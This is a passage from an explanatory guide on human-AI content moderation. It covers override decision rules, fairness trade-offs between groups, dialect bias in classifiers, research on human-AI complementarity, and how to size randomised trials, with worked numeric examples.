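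Finally, the model may predict something other than whether a post breaks the rule the moderator is applying. A model that scores "toxicity" will flag swearing on a site that allows it, and a model trained on past removals predicts what earlier moderators did, including their mistakes. The moderator should override a suggestion that conflicts with the site's policy, even if the model correctly predicted what it was trained to predict.

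### The cost of each mistake

Even with a good reason for doubt, the moderator is rarely certain. Let *p* be the chance that a post is a violation, C_w the cost of a wrongful removal and C_m the cost of a miss. Removing the post is a mistake only if it is harmless, so removal costs (1 − *p*) × C_w on average. Keeping it costs *p* × C_m on average. Removal is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_w < *p* × C_m

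which is the same as

*p* > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as missing a violation, the moderator should remove posts that are more than 50% likely to be violations. If a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 2/3, or about 67%. For credible threats of violence, a site might consider a miss twelve times as bad as a wrongful removal, which lowers the threshold to 1/13, or about 8%.

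The invented example with groups A and B, each with 200 violations and 800 harmless posts, shows how to estimate *p*. In each group, the AI suggests removing 190 of the violations, and moderators would keep 57 (30%) of these. In A, it also suggests removing 40 harmless posts, and moderators would keep 36 (90%) of these. Moderators would therefore keep 93 posts in A that the AI suggests removing, and 57 of them (61%) are violations. In B, the AI suggests removing 120 harmless posts, and moderators would keep 108 of these. That makes 165 posts in B that moderators would keep against the AI's suggestion, and only 57 of them (35%) are violations. The table also shows the opposite disagreement, where the AI suggests keeping a post and the moderator would remove it.

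| AI says | Moderator says | Group | Violations | Harmless posts | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Keep | A | 57 | 36 | 61% |
| Remove | Keep | B | 57 | 108 | 35% |
| Keep | Remove | A | 7 | 76 | 8% |
| Keep | Remove | B | 7 | 68 | 9% |

If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally bad, a moderator who would keep a post that the AI suggests removing should defer to the AI in group A and override it in group B. If a wrongful removal is twice as bad, the moderator should override the AI in both groups, because the 61% chance that the post breaks the rules in group A is below the 67% needed to justify removal. When the AI suggests keeping a post that the moderator would remove, the moderator should defer to the AI in both groups unless a missed violation is more than about ten times as bad as a wrongful removal.

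The rule minimises the total harm from mistakes, but it does not spread the mistakes equally between groups A and B. If wrongful removals and missed violations are equally harmful, the site would remove a post in B only when the moderator and the AI both favour removal. Wrongful removals in B would fall to 12, but 67 violations would stay up, compared with 10 in A. A site should also apply the rule to types of post, such as those with a reclaimed slur, since moderators seldom know which group a writer belongs to.

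These percentages are averages over all disagreements, and a specific piece of evidence can change them a lot. Suppose earlier messages show that an apparent threat in A was a reply to a joke, and that such context is five times as common with harmless posts as with violations. The odds of a violation then fall from 57:36 to 57:180, and the chance from 61% to 24%, so the moderator should override the AI in A as well. The percentages also depend on how common violations are. If 2.4% of posts in A were violations instead of 20%, the chance would be about 13% even without the extra evidence.

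### If the moderator and the AI make the same mistakes

The calculation keeps the example's assumption that the moderator and the AI err independently. In practice, both may misread the same joke and so agree about it. Shared errors like this leave fewer of the AI's false alarms among their disagreements, which makes its suggestions to remove more trustworthy in those cases.

Suppose that in A the moderator and the AI would wrongly remove 14 of the same harmless posts and miss 6 of the same violations, compared with the 4 and 3 expected by chance. The posts that the AI would remove and the moderator would keep then include 54 violations and 26 harmless posts, so the chance of a violation is 68%. The moderator should defer to the AI even if a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a miss. The conclusion for B when the two errors are equally bad is much harder to overturn. With the same 6 shared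 misses, the AI would also have to wrongly remove more than 66 of the 80 harmless posts that moderators wrongly remove, compared with 12 expected by chance.

If their mistakes overlap less than chance would predict, the figures hardly change. With no overlap, they would be 60% for A and 33% for B. A team can count the shared mistakes in its test set to find out which case applies. The override rule doesn't correct shared mistakes, because the moderator sees no disagreement to resolve.

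### A trial in child protection

Some of the best evidence that people can improve on an algorithm's advice comes from a field trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet there every weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) followed 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. For randomly chosen households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the county was to place each child in foster care within two years.

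The score summarised the family's past records but not the new allegation, which the team heard before looking at the score. The workers did not have to use the score, and the tool did not recommend a decision. Their notes show that they consulted the score in at least 73% of cases.

Children whose teams had the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046).

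The teams seem to have achieved this by getting better at choosing which children to investigate. They were not simply following the score, because they investigated high-scoring children no more often with the tool than without it. They also investigated about the same share of children overall. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had used the tool and on 6% when it had not. In their notes, teams with the tool also referred more often to changes over time and to who had custody, which suggests that a quick summary of the history helped them concentrate on the current situation.

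The closest parallel to an override is a team's decision not to investigate a child with the highest score, 20. When teams worked without the tool, these children later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, compared with only about 0.1 more when teams had it (p = 0.07). Teams that saw a very high score and still decided not to investigate therefore seem to have had good reasons.

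Teams with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores, but the two rates were similar when teams had the tool. Only 170 children in the trial, just under 4%, were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income also appeared to narrow by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a problem with a software command.

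Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm did better together than either would have done alone. The trial could test only the comparison with people alone, because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide by itself. For the other comparison, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, teams with the tool seemed to prevent slightly more harm, but the difference was not significant. The estimates also suggest that the algorithm alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

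### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Allegheny County uses a similar score when staff decide whether to investigate a report about a child. A call screener collects the facts and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared these decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20. Under that policy, staff would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff with the tool investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

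However, the gap had been 11.3 points before the county introduced the tool. Staff may have kept the algorithm from widening the gap, but they did not narrow it much compared with their earlier decisions. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in an extended version of the study.

| Gap between Black and white children's investigation rates | Original data | Corrected data |
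|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |

The corrected data reversed another finding. The algorithm alone had seemed more accurate than staff using the tool (51.0% against 46.5%), but with the corrected data it seemed slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate. The measure was doubtful anyway, because it counted an investigation as correct if someone soon reported the child again or the county later took the child into care, and both outcomes can depend on whether the county investigates.

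The comparison with the algorithm has other weaknesses. In the corrected data, the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of the children, compared with about 47% for staff. Staff also sometimes saw faulty scores, while the researchers used corrected ones, so in some apparent overrides staff may have been following a wrong score. The gap in investigation rates also does not show how many investigations were unnecessary.

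The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors, whose reasons for departing from the score closely match the grounds for an override. One screener wanted to close a case with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Many thought the score was too high for families with long records of using public services. Several said it did not adequately reflect the allegation. The research group GroupLens (2022) quotes another worker who thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant. These conversations took place in 2021, three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers had shown participants the racial gaps before asking how they kept decisions fair. The answers may therefore partly be justifications that participants formed later.

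### When judges override

Judges in Kentucky used similar freedom in a way that widened racial disparities. From June 2011, state law recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without bail, the money a defendant may have to pay to stay out of jail before trial. Judges could depart from the recommendation if they gave a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*. Lee and colleagues report that the economist Alex Albright found judges rejected the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores.

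Many overrides also seem to have been bad decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than random choice would have.

In sentencing, by contrast, Virginia judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores, according to Lee and colleagues' summary of a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Departures from the algorithm therefore treated age groups differently, but the summary gives no figures by race. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI and judges and found that judges often override the AI, but that there is little evidence about when this improves decisions.

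### Why overrides help in some settings

The child protection workers knew about the new allegation, an important fact that the Colorado score left out. They were also deciding whether to investigate, while the score estimated the chance of foster care within two years. A high chance does not mean that an investigation today would help. Bail judges have less of an advantage over an algorithm, because both are predicting whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime.

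Judges also have an incentive to be harsh. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released defendant fails to appear or commits a crime. If a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody can tell. Moderators face the same pressure if their managers hear about every abusive post that stays up but not about harmless posts that are removed.

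A recommendation can change this incentive. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared Kentucky decisions before and after the 2011 law. Judges already had the risk levels before the law, so the main change was the recommendation. The recommendation raised lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%, perhaps because judges could now share the blame for a mistake. A moderator may likewise feel safer following a suggestion to remove a post, even with good reasons to keep it.

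People seem freer to disregard a score that comes without a recommendation. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, admissions officers at a selective US university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, but showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21).

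The score may still have had some influence. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the data are compatible with an increase of up to 1.1 percentage points, about a quarter of that rate. The result also doesn't show that the officers decided well, but they had essays and recommendation letters to weigh against the score, and no default decision to overturn.

A score also shows how strongly the model leans one way, while the word "remove" alone does not. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of workers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

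Discussion with colleagues may also help. The Colorado teams had to agree unanimously, and in Allegheny County at least two people looked at every report. Grimon and Mills found signs that larger teams treated groups more equally when they had the tool, but they did not assign team size at random. No study has varied all these features separately, so it is unclear which matter most.

A moderator who works alone, spends a few seconds on each post and sees only the text the model saw is more like the bail judge than the Colorado team. Overrides are more likely to help in appeals, where the reviewer can read the whole conversation and the writer's explanation.

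### An override procedure

A moderation team could handle overrides like this:

1. Its guidance lists the types of post that the model often gets wrong and sets the relative cost of a wrongful removal and a miss for each category of violation.
2. The moderator picks a reason for each override: information the AI did not have, a known weakness of the model, a mismatch with the site's policy, or "other". If the reason is missing information, the moderator links to it.
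3. A second moderator reviews some of the disagreements without seeing the first moderator's decision or the AI's suggestion.
4. The team regularly compares how often moderators override the AI for each group, in each direction, and how often they are right.

Recording a reason should take no more effort than accepting the suggestion, given what Beck and colleagues found about extra work. In Allegheny County, supervisors had to document and review their reasons before overriding an investigation the tool marked as mandatory, and they still overrode 21% of them. Requiring reasons therefore need not stop people from using their judgement.

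Requiring staff to record their reasons for an override does not guarantee fair treatment either, as Kentucky shows. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with a tool that ranks homeless people in Allegheny County for housing support. Staff can use a questionnaire as well as the algorithm if they record why, and the higher score counts. White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to get the questionnaire, and those who got it were more likely to receive support. Much of this difference came from gaps in white clients' records and from eligibility rules, so it does not prove that staff were biased. But the racial gap in support persisted even though staff recorded their reasons.

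The example with groups A and B can help show which disagreements need a second moderator. Suppose the second moderator has the same error rates as the first and errs independently. The table shows the chance of a violation after the second opinion.

| AI | First moderator | Second moderator | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Keep | Keep | 35% | 15% |
| Remove | Keep | Remove | 92% | 79% |
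| Keep | Remove | Keep | 3% | 3% |
| Keep | Remove | Remove | 39% | 42% |

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly keeping one, the second opinion settles every case in which the AI suggests removing a post and the first moderator wants to keep it. This happens with 258 of the 2,000 posts, so giving each a second review would add about 13% to the number of reviews. A site that cannot afford this could start with account bans and the types of post that the model often gets wrong. If a post is in a dialect, the second moderator should know that dialect.

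When the AI suggests keeping a post and the first moderator votes to remove it, a second vote to remove is still not enough to justify removal if wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly keeping one. A decision to override the AI and remove the post should therefore rest on a specific fact, such as an earlier message that turns a harmless phrase into a threat. The second moderator should receive that fact and check it.

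Override rates can differ between two groups without bias. In the example, a moderator who follows the cost rule at equal costs overrides every disputed suggestion to remove in group B and none in group A. The team should check a random sample of overrides from each group against careful labels. It should also compare override rates for posts with similar AI scores in the same violation category, since the disparity in Kentucky appeared among defendants with the same level of risk. With 100 disputed suggestions per group, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

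The same records can show which moderators' overrides are usually right. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied greatly in how closely they followed risk assessments. Angelova and colleagues found that one judge in ten did at least as well as the algorithm when overriding it. A team could let moderators with a good record override the AI on their own and send other moderators' overrides to a second person for review.

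## Weighing accuracy against fairness

A rule that minimises the total harm from mistakes, like the cost rule for overrides, can still leave one group with most of them. A site that wants to treat groups equally has to decide what it wants to equalise. It could aim for:

- equal wrongful removal rates, so that it removes the same share of each group's harmless posts;
- equal miss rates, so that it leaves up the same share of each group's rule-breaking posts;
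- equal *precision*, so that the same share of its removals is correct in each group.

Each aim sounds reasonable, but a site generally cannot achieve all three when one group breaks the rules more often than another.

### Why the aims conflict

Suppose groups E and F each write 1,000 posts, and 200 of E's posts and 100 of F's break the rules. In both groups, the site removes 80% of violations and 5% of harmless posts. It removes 160 violations and 40 harmless posts from E, so its precision there is 80%. It removes 80 violations and 45 harmless posts from F, so its precision there is 64%.

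To reach 80% precision in F and still catch 80 violations, the site would have to cut its wrongful removals there from 45 to 20, or 2.2% of F's harmless posts. E's members would then lose harmless posts more than twice as often as F's. The site could lower E's wrongful removal rate to 2.2% too, but if precision stayed at 80%, it would catch only 36% of E's violations.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, where *p* is the share of a group's posts that break the rules:

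wrongful removal rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different shares of violating posts (*p*), their wrongful removal rates must differ, unless the site never removes a harmless post or never catches a violation. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a site can still have equal precision and miss rates, but the gap in wrongful removal rates may be large if *p* differs a lot between the groups.

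Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that rates US defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

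The best fairness goal depends on what happens after a post is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates across groups may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. By the same reasoning, a site might equalise miss rates when it flags posts for review, and wrongful removal rates when it removes posts or bans accounts. If moderators see a score, a given score should mean the same chance of a violation in every group.

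However, equal wrongful removal rates can mislead, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using them to measure fairness. Suppose a site wrongly removes 80 of a group's 800 harmless posts. If the group also wrote 800 birthday greetings and the site kept them all, the group's rate would fall from 10% to 5%, although the site treated the disputed posts no better. A site can also equalise the rates by treating the better-off group worse. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, equalising the false positive rates requires a lower threshold for the group with fewer true cases, so the system flags its members on weaker evidence.

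All three measures depend on correct labels. Suppose labellers mislabelled 30 of F's 45 wrongly removed posts as violations. The site's records would then show 88% precision and a 1.7% wrongful removal rate for F, so F would appear to get better treatment than E. F would also appear to break the rules more often than it does, which might seem to justify any remaining gap.

### Six designs compared

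In the worked example with groups A and B, 20% of each group's posts break the rules, so a design can meet all three aims. Moderators working alone meet all three, but they are less accurate than every other design in this table.

| Design | Accuracy | Wrongful removal rate, A / B | Miss rate, A / B | Precision, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators alone | 86% | 10% / 10% | 30% / 30% | 64% / 64% |
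| AI alone | 91% | 5% / 15% | 5% / 5% | 83% / 61% |
| Single suggestion on every post | 88.5% | 7.5% / 12.5% | 17.5% / 17.5% | 73% / 62% |
| Suggestion withheld for B | 88.25% | 7.5% / 10% | 17.5% / 30% | 73% / 64% |
| Suggestion shown only when the AI says "keep" | 89.25% | 5.25% / 5.75% | 31.75% / 31.75% | 76% / 75% |
| Most accurate combination | 93.55% | 5% / 1.5% | 5% / 33.5% | 83% / 92% |

The first three rows come from the worked example, in which moderators adopt the AI's answer in half of all disagreements. Withholding the suggestion for B gives A the results of the single suggestion and B the results of moderators alone, so the overall accuracy is the average of 90.5% and 86%.

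When the site shows only "keep" suggestions, moderators decide alone on every post that the AI would remove. Without advice, they would remove 80 harmless posts in each group. In A, the AI would also remove 4 of these, so moderators see no suggestion and remove them. They see "keep" on the other 76 and still remove half, making 42 wrongful removals, or 5.25%. The same calculation for B gives 12 + 34 = 46, or 5.75%. Moderators would also catch 140 violations without advice, but the AI wrongly suggests "keep" for 7 of them. Moderators follow half of these suggestions, which raises missed violations from 60 to 63.5, or 31.75%.

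The cost rule, with both errors treated as equally bad, gives the most accurate combination. The AI decides in A, and in B the site removes a post only if the moderator and the AI both flag it. In B, the AI flags 15% of harmless posts and the moderator also flags 10% of those, so the site wrongly removes 1.5%. The AI catches 95% of violations and the moderator also flags 70% of those, so the site removes 66.5% and misses 33.5%. Accuracy is 95% in A and 92.1% in B.

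This combination makes the fewest mistakes, but its miss rate is nearly seven times as high in B as in A. Showing only "keep" suggestions nearly closes the gap in wrongful removals but adds 28.5 misses in each group compared with the single suggestion. Moderators make 54 fewer wrongful removals in B but only 18 fewer in A, so accuracy in A falls from 90.5% to 89.45%. Withholding the suggestion for B is a poor compromise because it prevents 20 wrongful removals in B but adds 25 misses, and it leaves half of the original gap in wrongful removals.

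The "keep" design also assumes that moderators do not treat a missing suggestion as advice to remove the post, though they would probably learn to do so. The site could hide some "keep" suggestions at random to make a missing suggestion less informative, but then moderators would get fewer useful suggestions.

### Who suffers from each error

The table groups posts by who wrote them, but missed violations harm the people they attack, who may belong to either group. If B's members talk mostly to one another, many of the missed violations in B's posts will target other members of B.

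Suppose all of them do. Replacing the single suggestion with the most accurate combination would then spare B's members 88 wrongful removals but expose them to 32 more violations. They would be worse off if a missed violation did more than 2.75 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. The site should therefore ask B's members how they weigh the two harms before deciding that fewer wrongful removals are fairer to them.

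Real systems often miss hate speech against a group and also wrongly flag harmless posts by or about that group. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found that classifiers trained on five sets of tweets were all more likely to call African American English abusive. They warned that such systems may discriminate against the groups that abuse often targets. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial services they tested missed a lot of coded hate speech, particularly against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that challenge hate. In a test with 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 harmless ones.

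A model that relies on swear words may block friends who swear at each other and let through contempt in polite language. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) examined AutoMod, the automatic filter on the streaming site Twitch. Nearly 73% of the harmless messages it blocked from one dataset contained profanity. Changing such a model's threshold would only reduce one error by increasing the other, so the targeted group needs a model that is better at telling harmless messages from harmful ones.

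Staffing also affects fairness. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimated that, at the staffing levels platforms reported, moderation meaningfully reduced exposure to hate speech in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. A site could treat dialects equally within each of these languages and still leave speakers of some languages with almost no protection.

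### Using dialect or group in a rule

The most accurate way to combine the human and AI judgments treats the same disagreement differently in groups A and B, because the AI's suggestion to remove a post is weaker evidence in B. A rule that ignores the group cannot correct for that difference.

Knowing the group adds little accuracy in this example. If wrongful removals and missed violations are equally bad, the best rule that ignores groups is to remove a post only when the moderator and the AI both flag it. This rule is 92.5% accurate, about one percentage point below the most accurate combination. It wrongly removes 0.5% of A's harmless posts and 1.5% of B's, and it misses 33.5% of violations in both groups. It also saves work, because moderators need to review only the 540 of 2,000 posts that the AI flags. However, it misses 57 more violations in A than the site would miss by following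 the AI there.

Even the one-point advantage requires the site to know each writer's group, which it usually has to guess. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimated dialect using a model, trained on 60 million tweets, that gives the probability that a tweet belongs to each of four categories. If such guesses were wrong for more than about 29% of posts in each group, and the errors were unrelated to those of the AI and the moderator, the group-based rule would be less accurate than the one that ignores groups.

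Knowing the group may not settle what a post means either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement within each community was low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21). It was only slightly higher when annotators assumed the writer belonged to the community (0.18) than when they assumed the writer did not (0.15).

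Whether a slur was derogatory and whether the writer was using it about themselves were more closely linked to whether annotators would report the post. The study had only 21 completed annotation tasks, by people recruited through AI research networks, so other members of these communities may agree more or less. Still, the finding is a reason to base rules on how a post uses a slur rather than on who wrote it. A rule that depends on dialect could also encourage abusers to imitate the dialect with the more lenient threshold.

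A site could instead tell moderators a post's likely dialect, which made annotators more lenient in a study that Sabadin and colleagues review. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this information can also reinforce people's implicit biases. A moderator who associates a dialect with aggression might become harsher after seeing the label, so a site should test whether labels make its moderators more lenient or harsher.

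Dialect can reveal ethnic origin, so collecting it raises privacy problems. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the law extends this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. For high-risk systems, the conditions include showing that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough and deleting the sensitive data once the bias is corrected. These conditions seem to fit a temporary test better than a permanent rule that guesses every writer's ethnicity.

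A team can also use dialect labels during training without needing them to classify new posts. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes a method that estimates the dialect of the training posts and then trains the classifier to rely less on signs of African American English. The team still needs a test set with dialect labels to check that the method worked.

### When people and AI do better together

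Only the most accurate combination in the table beats both the moderators and the AI, a result called *complementarity*. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that complementarity is uncommon in decisions like these. Across 370 comparisons from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, people with AI did on average 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

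| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Average difference |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

One of the reviewed studies used the same design for several tasks. The AI was better than people at detecting fake hotel reviews, and the two together did worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

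The results varied a lot between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis limited to generative AI, found much the same pattern. It used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

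Only 171 of those comparisons included the AI working alone. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but the analysis cannot show that this caused the improvement. The AI agents may also have made undetected mistakes, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Dividing the work between people and an AI improved accuracy in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People and an AI each checked 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. People did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%), and sending them only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same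 sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when raters also saw the AI's search results and quotations without its verdict. Showing the verdict and the AI's confidence made them rely too much on the AI. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that steered them more strongly toward an answer became harmful. Professional moderators have far more practice than these raters, so a site should not assume they would benefit as much.

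A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about matters such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI systems. A majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. Because they made different mistakes, someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time. But across 260 combinations of methods and data, even the best rules for choosing between them averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two.

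AI help also made people's mistakes more like the AI's. In one design, people saw up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. On questions that the AI got wrong, the human majority was right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. The researchers did not randomly assign the help, and they chose questions that were hard for both people and AI. Even so, the result suggests that showing several answers may not preserve moderators' ability to correct the AI, because they may pick its top answer anyway.

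In other fields, people and AI have done better together than separately. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model managed stock about 10% better than the better of the two alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 2,100 cases, mixed groups of doctors and AI models made more accurate diagnoses than groups of only doctors or only AI models. The benefit was clearest for open-ended questions, whereas most moderation decisions are closer to yes or no.

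Higher average accuracy can also leave one group worse off. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an invented example with two equally common kinds of medical case. The table shows the average error in rating disease severity.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of case | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second kind of case | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
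| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A doctor using an algorithm can make fewer errors on average than either would alone, even though patients with some kinds of case would be better off with the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that a pair with this average advantage, called complementarity, cannot improve on the person for every kind of case if its error rate within each kind lies between the person's and the algorithm's. To improve on the person for every kind, the pair would need an algorithm that was better than the person for every kind, and then the pair could never beat the algorithm.

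The paper concludes that at least one group does worse than it would with human moderators alone, but the proof shows only that at least one group does not improve. A site can avoid making that group worse off by withholding AI suggestions on the types of post that moderators judge more accurately than the AI does.

The proof also does not cover cases in which two opinions together are better than either one. In group B, moderators are right 86% of the time and the AI 87%, but requiring both to agree before removing a post raises accuracy to 92.1%. In both groups, therefore, the most accurate combination is more accurate than moderators alone. But the miss rate in B rises from 30% to 33.5%, so people attacked in B's posts get slightly less protection than they had without AI.

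## Checking the design in use

Few of the experiments on how to show, word and time AI advice tested professional moderators. A design that worked for crowdworkers in one session may fail for moderators who work through a queue every day. A site should therefore introduce a new design as a randomised trial and keep parts of the trial running after launch.

### Running the trial

Suppose a site wants to add AI suggestions to a queue where moderators have so far worked alone. Having measured its baseline, it could proceed like this:

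1. It writes down which groups it will compare, how it will measure wrongful removals and misses, and how large a gap between groups will stop the rollout.
2. It randomly assigns either posts or moderators to work with or without suggestions.
3. It mixes in old posts with known answers, some of them with a suggestion that the team knows is wrong.
4. Labellers who see neither the suggestion nor the moderator's decision label a random sample of each group's posts.
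5. It expands the design only if the gap stays within the limit, and it goes on withholding the suggestion for a small share of posts.

Randomising which posts come with suggestions takes fewer moderators than randomising which moderators see them, because each moderator works both with and without suggestions, so personal differences largely cancel out. But bias from the suggestions can carry over to the posts that the same moderators judge unaided. Randomising moderators avoids this but requires a large team. A small team can randomise posts and treat any rise in bias it finds as a minimum estimate, since carry-over can hide part of the effect.

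Trials can also find that AI help reduces a bias. Wikipedia's volunteer moderators see algorithmic flags on suspicious edits alongside social signals, such as whether the editor has an account. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020) estimated that flags made moderators more likely to undo edits, especially those by established editors, whose misconduct they might otherwise have overlooked. Other users were also less likely to reverse the moderators' decisions. That could mean the decisions were better, or only that other users trusted the flags too, so a trial needs labels from people who have not seen the flags.

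### How many posts a trial needs

In the worked example with groups A and B, suggestions raised the wrongful removal rate in B from 10% to 12.5%. The number of harmless posts needed to detect such a rise is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For rates of 10% and 12.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.199 / 0.000625, or about 2,500 harmless posts from B with suggestions and another 2,500 without. A trial with 800 of each would detect the rise only about a third of the time.

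| Aim | Harmless posts per group, in each half of the trial |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 10% to 12.5% in one group | 2,500 |
| The same, with a 90% chance of success | 3,350 |
| Show that the rise is larger than in another group, whose rate stays at 10% | 4,800 |
| Detect the rise when the trial randomises moderators instead of posts | 8,700 |

The last row assumes that each moderator judges 250 harmless posts from the group and that moderators' wrongful removal rates typically differ from the average by about 3 percentage points. The trial would then need about 35 moderators in each half.

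If only half of the posts in the queue are harmless, a team has to label 5,000 to find 2,500 harmless ones. It can save work by labelling every removed post but only one in five of the posts that moderators kept, then counting each labelled post from the kept group five times. This measures wrongful removals well, but it measures harmful posts that moderators kept less precisely.

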